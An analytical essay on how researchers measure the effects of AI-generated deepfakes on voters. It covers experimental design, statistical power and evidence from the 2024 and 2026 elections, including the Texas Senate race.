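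Generated pictures can also differ from genuine ones in quality, which makes their effects harder to compare. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), an experiment with 817 American adults, participants rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. A generated portrait might therefore help a candidate because it has better lighting. A generated picture may also have a visible mark or flaw in one corner, so researchers for *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) covered the same corner of every picture, real or generated, with a white patch.

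Researchers can also run the same experiment with and without images. *Worth 1000 Words?* randomly assigned people to an image version or a table version of an experiment on choosing between political candidates. A difference in results would show that the images changed people's answers, but not which feature was responsible.

Even if an edit changed only the tears, the two pictures would not be information equivalent, because viewers could infer from the tears that Levy Armstrong was frightened, guilty or mistreated. A researcher measuring how much harm the picture did should count those inferences as part of its effect, but would have to measure them separately to explain why it did harm.

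### One fake or many

An experiment that tests one fake measures only the effect of that fake, however many people take part. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that an experiment using a single example to represent a whole category has, in effect, a sample of one.

Research on whether jurors believe child witnesses illustrates the problem. Some studies found children less credible than adults, some found them more credible, and others found no difference. Most had filmed only one or two children and adults reading a script. A later study filmed 42 witnesses, 14 each of eight-year-olds, twelve-year-olds and adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups, and a randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier studies had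 mostly measured whether one particular child was more convincing than one particular adult.

Deepfakes may vary as much as witnesses. Suppose the true effects of different fakes have a standard deviation of 0.10 around their average. The standard error, which is about half the 95% margin of error, is then:

standard error = √(0.10² / number of fakes + 2 / people per group)

This assumes that each person sees one picture and that the fakes are a random sample.

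| Fakes | People per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.103 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 0.030 |
| 40 | 30,000 | 0.018 |

When an experiment uses only one fake, recruiting ten times as many people hardly helps, because the error can never fall below 0.10. With 40 fakes, the lower limit is about 0.016. An experiment with one fake also cannot show how much the effect varies from one fake to another, so its published margin of error leaves this uncertainty out.

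Few deepfake experiments have used more than one or two videos, partly because convincing ones used to be expensive. Pictures are easier to collect. Wittenberg and colleagues used 14 posts in their first experiment on AI labels and 29 in their second, which makes their averages more informative than a result from one post. But journalists or fact-checkers had already exposed those fakes, so the experiments couldn't include convincing fakes that nobody had caught.

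Showing each person many pictures also causes problems. According to *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*, detecting smaller differences may take more than 100 stimuli, enough to tire people and make their answers less valid. Planned missingness avoids this by showing each person only some of the pictures. The order of the pictures can also significantly change people's ratings, as Arteaga (2025) found in an experiment for the polling company YouGov, reported in *The impact of image order and respondent instructions on subjective image ratings*.

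Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that researchers don't always need dozens of stimuli. In many situations, five to ten can be more than enough if researchers choose them carefully and report the result for each one. He warns that an average can hide opposite effects. In one experiment, students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in closed or expansive poses. On average, they chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But the pose made a significant difference for about half of those partners individually. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and only 13% in an expansive one.

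Simonsohn's advice suits research on why a picture has an effect. For example, five carefully matched pairs of pictures could show whether realism increases belief. But people debating elections usually need to know how much fakes change opinion on average, and estimating that requires a larger and more representative set of pictures.

### How many people an experiment needs

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual test for statistical significance, the number of people they need is:

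people per group = 15.7 / effect²

An experiment needs about 390 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, and about 1,570 per group to detect one of 0.10. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 per group. An experiment with 278 people in two equal groups, about the size of the one by Dobber and colleagues, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 or larger.

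Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. With 278 people, an estimate has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.10, every significant result in the right direction would be more than twice the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, published studies will make fakes look more powerful than they are.

These numbers apply to the effect of particular fakes. Estimating the average effect across many fakes requires enough pictures as well as enough people. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that adding participants raises power only up to a limit that depends on the stimuli. Suppose, as before, that the average effect is 0.05 and effects vary between fakes by 0.10. With ten fakes, the chance of detecting the average effect could not exceed about 35%, even with unlimited participants. Reaching 80% would take at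 least 32 fakes.

A cheaper way to gain statistical power is to ask for people's opinions both before and after they see the picture. Someone's earlier rating of a politician predicts much of their later one, so researchers can subtract the predictable part. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the number of people needed falls by 64%, from 6,300 per group to about 2,300. This doesn't work for a fictional politician, whom nobody can rate in advance. The first question may also make people keep their answers consistent, or hint at what the researchers are testing. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that much of the confidence in this method comes from one paper with six experiments, all on convenience samples of relatively professional survey-takers.

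AI can also make these measurements a little more precise. Ben-Michael and Branson use a model to predict how people will respond to each stimulus, then correct those predictions with real answers. In a simulation with social media comments, this improved precision by up to 20%, equivalent to having 20% more participants. Without the correction, deliberately poor predictions cut precision by more than 40%.

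### When people choose what to see

Experiments that make participants view a fake include people who would have scrolled past it in a feed. These people may react differently from those who would have chosen to look at it.

Suppose one person in five would choose to watch a fake video of a senator. Most of these people already dislike her, so the video lowers their rating of her by only 1 point. It would lower everyone else's by 6 points. An experiment that showed it to everyone would find an average fall of 5 points, five times the effect on the people who would choose to watch. An experiment could also understate the effect if the people drawn to such videos were the easiest to persuade.

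*Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) describes a design that separates people who want information from people who do not. Participants first said which information about COVID-19 vaccines they wanted, and had an incentive to answer truthfully. The researchers then partly randomised what each person received, so some people got information they had not wanted. With the same design, researchers could measure the effect of fake videos separately for people who wanted to watch them and people who did not. But this requires a much larger sample. If only one person in five wants to watch, putting 6,300 such people in each of two experimental groups means recruiting about 63,000 people in total.

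Researchers can also put the fake in an imitation feed and let people scroll. If a third of them stop to look, and the fake has an effect of 0.15 on those who do, the average effect on the whole group is 0.05. Detecting that effect would take nine times as many people as a study that showed the fake to everyone. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, found a similar contrast between survey experiments and real events. Information about Medicare and immigration changed people's knowledge and attitudes in the experiments, but two real government announcements on the same topics had no discernible effect, except among people who had been exposed to the news.

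Survey respondents don't always look at the pictures they are shown. *Respondent Processing of Images in Web Surveys* reports two eye-tracking studies in which fewer than half of the respondents looked at the images, and the images affected the answers only of those who looked. A picture that is the subject of the question should get more attention than one that only illustrates it, but some participants will still skip it.

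Researchers can track attention directly while people choose what to read. *Escaping the Filter Bubble* (2026) combined eye tracking with recordings of brain activity as people browsed and read news, because earlier gaze studies had relied on fixed images or set decisions. But the equipment makes it hard to recruit the thousands of people needed to detect small changes in opinion.

### Questions that make people suspicious

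Participants who guess what researchers hope to find may give answers that support it, which is called a demand effect. This effect seems to be smaller in survey experiments than critics fear. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total and told some of them what the researchers expected. Telling them did not change the results.

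In experiments on fakes, asking whether a picture is authentic can create the doubt the question is supposed to measure. Groh and colleagues found that people notice far more deepfakes when asked to look for them. Showing a high share of edited pictures can make this worse. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, 59 people judged whether AI had modified each of 60 pictures. Each picture had five versions, four of them edited. If each person saw the five versions equally often, 48 of their 60 pictures were edited, a larger share than most people see in an ordinary feed. Someone who always answered "modified" would then have been right 80% of the time.

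Asking people whether a picture is authentic can make them suspicious of it. Researchers can ask about opinions first and authenticity last, though by then people may have forgotten the picture. They can also put unrelated tasks in between, as Wittenberg and colleagues did in their experiments on labels, but that makes the survey longer. They could also randomly choose who gets the authenticity question, to measure how much suspicion it creates.

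### What researchers can ethically show

Researchers are least willing to show participants the fakes that might do the most damage. When choosing posts, Wittenberg and colleagues left out images they thought might be especially persuasive or harmful, including those that contained serious allegations of personal misconduct or discriminatory content, or that related to active international conflicts. They also included roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans to avoid influencing an election. These precautions are sensible, but leaving out such images means the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of labels on a fabricated image of a bribe or massacre.

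Debriefing, which means telling participants the truth afterwards, limits how long an experiment can last. Participants in the label experiments received links to fact-checks and had to confirm in writing that they understood the content was fake. After that, researchers can only measure how well the correction worked, not how long the deception would have lasted. Debriefing also makes people unsuitable for similar research, so nobody from the first label experiment could join the second.

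Researchers could learn whether the effect lasts by postponing the debriefing for a month, but participants would remain deceived in the meantime, perhaps while they voted. They might also repeat the false story to friends, who would never be debriefed. Some participants would drop out before learning the truth. Using a fictional politician avoids harming a real candidate, but then participants know nothing else about the politician to weigh against the fake.

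### Fakes that go out of date

Image generators improve faster than journals can publish studies of them. The label experiments took place in October and December 2023, but the paper didn't appear until May 2025. One of its pictures came from Midjourney version 4. Wittenberg and colleagues add that the audience changes too, because many people in 2023 knew little about generative AI and might interpret a label differently later.

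Better records would make experiments easier to repeat. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) treats the instructions given to an image generator as part of a study's method, to be archived with the pictures. But the same instruction can produce a different picture once a company updates its model. Researchers can avoid this by using a model they can download and keep, as Imai and Nakamura did with two versions of Stable Diffusion, though fakes made with an unchanged model will eventually look dated.

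Repeating an experiment with both old and new fakes would help separate changes in the technology from changes in the audience. Suppose people believed 50% of a set of fakes in 2023, and that in 2026 a similar group believed 40% of the same fakes and 60% of new ones. Comparing only each year's latest fakes would show that belief had risen by 10 percentage points. Including the old set would show that belief in the same pictures had fallen by 10 points, and that the 2026 group's belief in the new pictures was 20 points higher than in the old ones. Researchers would have to leave out any old fake that had since become famous, because people might recognise it instead of judging it.

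## What the elections of 2024 and 2026 can show

In an election, unlike in most experiments, people come across fakes in everyday life and then cast real votes. But no one can rerun the election without the fakes. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* makes a similar point about advertising in general, noting that a candidate can't run a second campaign as a control group. Researchers can still use experiments to estimate how large an effect to expect, and then ask whether an election result could have revealed it.

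### From an experiment to an electorate

An experiment measures people who have just seen a picture. Across an electorate, many voters never see it, and those who do have time to forget it. A rough estimate allows for both:

change in vote share = share of voters exposed × effect on those exposed × share of the effect that lasts until the vote

If 20% of voters see a fake that lowers their support for a candidate by 2 percentage points, and 30% of that drop remains on election day, the candidate loses 0.20 × 2 × 0.30 = 0.12 percentage points, or 12 votes in every 10,000. All the values in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much each one matters.

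| Scenario | Exposed | Effect in points | Lasting | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 2 | 30% | 0.12 |
| Few voters see the fake | 5% | 2 | 30% | 0.03 |
| Most voters see it | 60% | 2 | 30% | 0.36 |
| It is unusually damaging | 20% | 5 | 30% | 0.30 |
| It appears just before the vote | 20% | 2 | 100% | 0.40 |
| All three at their highest | 60% | 5 | 100% | 3.00 |

Changing any one value alone still leaves the candidate's loss below half a point. A candidate would lose several points only if the fake were widely seen, very damaging and fresh in voters' minds. Even 30% may be too high for a fake released weeks before the vote, since most of the damage from the false Pelosi and Buma speeches had faded within a week.

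The formula leaves out people who only hear about the fake, and any backlash against its sponsor. It also assumes that those who see it in real life react like the participants in the experiment.

A loss of 0.12 points can change the winning margin by up to 0.24 points, because a voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. A voter who stays at home changes the margin by only one vote.

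### What ordinary advertisements do

The best benchmark for the middle term comes from conventional ads. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people in a new sample to watch either campaign ads or a car insurance ad. Participants then rated the candidate from 1 to 5 and said how they would vote.

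On average, an ad moved the candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the direction its sponsor wanted, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.09. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval of about −0.7 to 2.1, so the average effect on votes could have been zero. The 2 percentage points assumed above are therefore near the top of the plausible range for an average ad. Using 0.7 instead lowers the estimated loss across the electorate from 0.12 percentage points to 0.04.

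Coppock and colleagues found little sign that large effects in opposite directions were cancelling out to produce this small average. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ads, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, as did people inside and outside battleground states. Estimates for vote choice did vary between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. That variation could have been chance, but if it was real, about one ad in twenty moved votes by 4 points or more.

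The weekly results also show that a single test can mislead. Estimated effects on the candidate's rating ran from nearly −0.5 to 0.43. If journals had published only the statistically significant estimates, readers would have seen four, three of them for ads that seemed to backfire. The 0.43 figure comes from *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, which corrects eight errors in the original paper without changing its conclusions.

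A fabricated scandal could have a larger effect than an ordinary ad because it gives voters something new to hold against a candidate. If ratings in the 2016 experiments had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is plausible for a scale of 1 to 5, the average ad moved them by 0.035 standard deviations. The deepfake of Elizabeth Warren lowered her rating by nearly four times as much. But it did not lower her rating significantly more than the attack ad in the same experiment, so the larger effect may be due more to the target or the setting than to the fabrication.

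Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital ads in a randomised field experiment and compared the Democratic share of the vote between precincts, the small areas in which American officials count votes. Because the experiment measured actual votes, its result reflects the combined effect of exposure, persuasion and forgetting. The ads appeared on screens more than 1.1 million times, and their estimated effect on the vote was small and fairly precise.

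### The case that fears about 2024 were overblown

The 2024 American election was the first with AI generators widely available to the public. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to PolitiFact, and experts warned about deepfakes of candidates. By December, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the expected wave of deceptive deepfakes had not really arrived. In many countries, the most visible use of AI was for memes that nobody tried to pass off as real.

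Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that this was predictable. Generated misinformation can change votes only if there is more of it, voters notice it, and it persuades them. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and see the second as the main obstacle. Voters already face more political messages than they have time to absorb. People who want false stories can find plenty without AI, so a larger supply doesn't necessarily lead anyone to consume more.

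They base their view of persuasion on research that predates the fakes. One study removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates. In another, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, but changed turnout only slightly. Party loyalty and social position shape most votes long before a campaign begins.

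The essay also collects counts from the elections themselves.

| Place | What people counted | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Britain | Viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | The same | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
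| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers rated | Under 1% |

These figures make it very unlikely that deceptive fakes circulated in large numbers, but like other counts, they provide little information about audiences and omit fakes that nobody detected.

Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces such as gaps between polls and results. This argument holds only for large effects. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points on a candidate's support. Averaging many polls reduces the random error but not the errors the polls share, so a shift of one point would be very hard to spot, and a shift of 0.12 points would be impossible to spot. Simon and Altay likewise conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones.

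Their case is strongest as a judgement about 2024. They note that AI could have had little effect on persuasion that year partly because campaigns seldom used it to persuade people. That also makes the year a weak test of what heavy use would do. The research on ordinary persuasion is a better reason to expect small effects from later fakes too.

### Where a small effect could matter

Small effects can still decide close races. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. A change of 0.12 percentage points there would have moved about 7,000 voters. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock said that effects like those in his study could make the difference between winning and losing a close election. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) cite research in which small effects per person added up to meaningful ones when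 a campaign advertised heavily in a competitive race.

That is a good reason not to dismiss small effects, but it applies equally to the weather, ballot design and anything else that influences a few thousand people. In a race this close, many things were decisive, and no one could show that a particular fake was one of them.

Hewitt and colleagues also found that campaigns struggle to predict which ads will persuade, and that testing helps them choose. AI could make testing more useful by making it cheap to produce dozens of versions. But a campaign would still have to pay to show the winning version, so the gains go mainly to campaigns with money.

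Local contests also differ because voters may know almost nothing about the candidates. Simon and Altay accept in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of their argument, that generated content could have more impact where few other messages circulate. With the starting values above, a candidate in an electorate of 4,000 would lose about five votes. If half the voters saw the fake and it had a lasting effect of 5 points on them, the candidate would lose 100.

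The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in which three Republican-endorsed men published AI clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. The men lost, but they might have lost by more without the clips, so their defeat doesn't show that such clips are harmless in local races.

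When a fake appears just before a vote, voters have less time to forget it or see it corrected. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in 2023, a fake audio clip spread that seemed to implicate the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud. His pro-Russian rival won. Simon and Altay say the clip's effect is unclear, and that older causes such as distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia could explain both its popularity and the result.

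A late fake also has less time to reach people. If the whole effect lasts but only 5% of voters see the fake, the loss is 0.10 points, slightly less than with the starting values. Field research gives another reason for doubt. Kalla and Broockman, quoted by Coppock, Green and Porter, concluded in a review that in general elections "any persuasion near election day fails reliably". But their review covered ordinary campaigning, which differs from an apparent recording of a crime.

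A fake released late in a campaign may be meant to affect turnout instead of opinion. Just before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people to save their vote for the general election. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took under 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center (2024). A false instruction like this doesn't have to change anyone's view of a candidate to work, so research on persuasion is a poor guide to its effect.

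Some harms would not appear in a vote count. The British research that found only 16 viral cases also found that people had used AI to stir up hatred against politicians and spread confusion. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid told Michigan Public that before 2024 he had worried less about one devastating fake than about "death by a thousand cuts". Nate Persily expressed concern in Axios that people will dismiss real footage, which could happen even if no votes change. Evidence that fakes left an election result unchanged neither supports nor refutes these concerns.

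### Losing candidates and losing ads

Campaigns used far more generated material in the 2026 midterms than in 2024, so the 2026 results might seem a better test. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal wrote that the electoral impact of the generated ads was still unknown. The day after the vote, Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, concluded that the ads "clearly didn't resonate" with voters.

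The evidence for that conclusion is a series of defeats. Michael Lee, the Republican majority leader of North Carolina's Senate, ran an AI ad that showed his opponent Jessica Bichler, a yoga teacher, tied in knots. She beat him 53% to 47%. In Oregon, Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican running for the House, posted a video of leading Democrats laughing before a satanic altar. Both Democrats he named, Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum, won re-election. But Kotek was running for governor, so her victory doesn't show how the video affected his own race.

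The larger problem is that Republicans and their allies had paid for most of the generated ads, in a year when Republicans lost heavily. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms. Suppose a national swing took 5 points from every Republican, and generated ads won back 1 point for those who used them. Those candidates would still have finished 4 points worse off than before, and many would have lost even though the ads had helped them.

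Contests within a party avoid part of this problem, because a swing against Republicans can't explain why one Republican beats another. Jackson (2026) reported for NPR in July, when most of the year's contests so far had been primaries, that candidates who embraced AI content had seen mixed results. Mixed results are consistent with a small effect in either direction or no effect, and the report doesn't compare these candidates with similar ones who avoided AI.

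Researchers could make that comparison for the general election by checking whether Republicans with generated ads did better or worse, relative to past results and the national swing, than Republicans in similar districts without them. Even then, a difference could have other causes, since struggling candidates may have been readier to try risky ads, and party committees concentrate their money on close races. A stronger design would repeat the precinct experiment, showing a generated ad in some randomly chosen places, a conventional ad with the same message in others, and no ad in the rest.

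A candidate's defeat also may not show that a video failed, since some videos may have had aims other than winning votes. The filmmaker Charles Curran made an AI video of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, as a Batman-like saviour of Los Angeles. It passed five million views, but many of those viewers could not vote in the city, and Pratt was eliminated in the mayoral primary. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos appeal mainly to online influencers who already support the candidate, and can bring in followers and donations.

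### The Senate race in Texas

Who won an election doesn't show whether deepfakes affected the vote. James Talarico was the target of some of the year's best-known deepfakes, and the use of generated ads became an issue in the campaign. He then beat Ken Paxton by 12 points (Mesa, 2026, *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas*). That result could be taken as evidence that deepfakes don't work, or that they backfire, as Sarah Kreps had suggested they might, but the same reasoning applied to Slovakia, where the target lost, would lead to the conclusion that they are decisive.

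Talarico's 12-point margin is consistent with very different effects of the fakes. If they reduced his margin by 3 points, he would have won by 15 without them. If they made no difference, he would have won by 12, and if a backlash added 3 points, by 9.

There were many other reasons for the result. Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, mentions Paxton's history of scandals, which troubled some moderate Republicans, and Talarico's appeal to churchgoers and younger voters. More college-educated people had also been moving to Texas's cities. In 2018, also a midterm under Trump, the Democrat Beto O'Rourke had lost the state by only 2.6 points.

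The two sides together spent $560 million, and Elon Musk spent at least $224 million to help Paxton. Andrew Mamo, Talarico's lead strategist, told Mesa that the campaign won by telling a story and being "normal". He also credits early ads and an effort to reach Latino voters. Mamo has an interest in crediting strategy, but his account is no weaker evidence than one that credits the deepfakes.

Some of the campaign's false claims did not depend on AI. When Talarico had the flu in the autumn and missed nearly two weeks of public events, Paxton's campaign fed rumours that he was in a mental health facility in Ohio. The facility said it had never treated him, and the rumour collapsed within hours. Nobody can separate any effect this rumour had on his candidacy from that of the synthetic videos.

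A backlash against the fakes is very unlikely to have given Talarico his victory, though it could well have been worth a point or two. To account for his whole 12-point margin, it would have had to switch about 6% of voters from Paxton to him. Even if every voter saw the fakes and none of the effect faded, that is nearly three times the upper end of the estimate for an average ad in 2016.

A comparison with Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who ran for governor of Texas on the same day, would reduce the uncertainty, because both candidates faced the same voters and national mood. But they had different opponents, budgets and personal appeal, so even a large gap between their results would not isolate the effect of the deepfakes.
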